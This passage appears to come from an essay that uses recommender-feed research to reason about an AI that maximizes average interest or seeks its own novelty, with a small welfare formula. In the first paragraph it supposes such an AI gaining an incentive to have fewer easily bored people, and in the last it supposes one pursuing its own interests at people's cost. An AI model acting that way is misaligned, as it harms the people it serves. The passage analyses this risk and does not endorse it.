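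Even a feed may score higher after losing users if its score is an average. Suppose nine users each give a system a score of 4 and a tenth gives it 9. If the nine leave, the total drops from 45 to 9, but the average doubles from 4.5 to 9. A company that sells advertising cares about the total, so it would try to keep the nine. But accuracy is an average, and the simulated news recommender that maximized it usually ended up with only one type of user. An AI that maximized people's average interest would have a similar incentive to have fewer easily bored people.

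An AI that sought what was new and interesting to itself might not need an audience. Outrage holds people's attention because they care who has wronged whom, but political insults are so repetitive that a machine might learn little from them. The research on feeds therefore gives little reason to expect that such an AI would spread hostility, or that it would share human tastes, such as our enjoyment of music.

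The favourable evidence fares no better. In the experiments with serendipity, the successful methods rewarded surprises only if people responded well to them. If the interest belongs to the machine and people get nothing from it, the example with square roots becomes

welfare = √(1 − x)

Welfare is then 0.95 when x is 0.1, 0.71 when x is 0.5 and 0 when x is 1. It falls from the start, so even a moderate amount of interest-seeking makes people worse off. An AI trained on human writing would probably share some human interests, so it would fall somewhere between this formula and the original one. Experiments on feeds can't show where, because they measure only what interests people.
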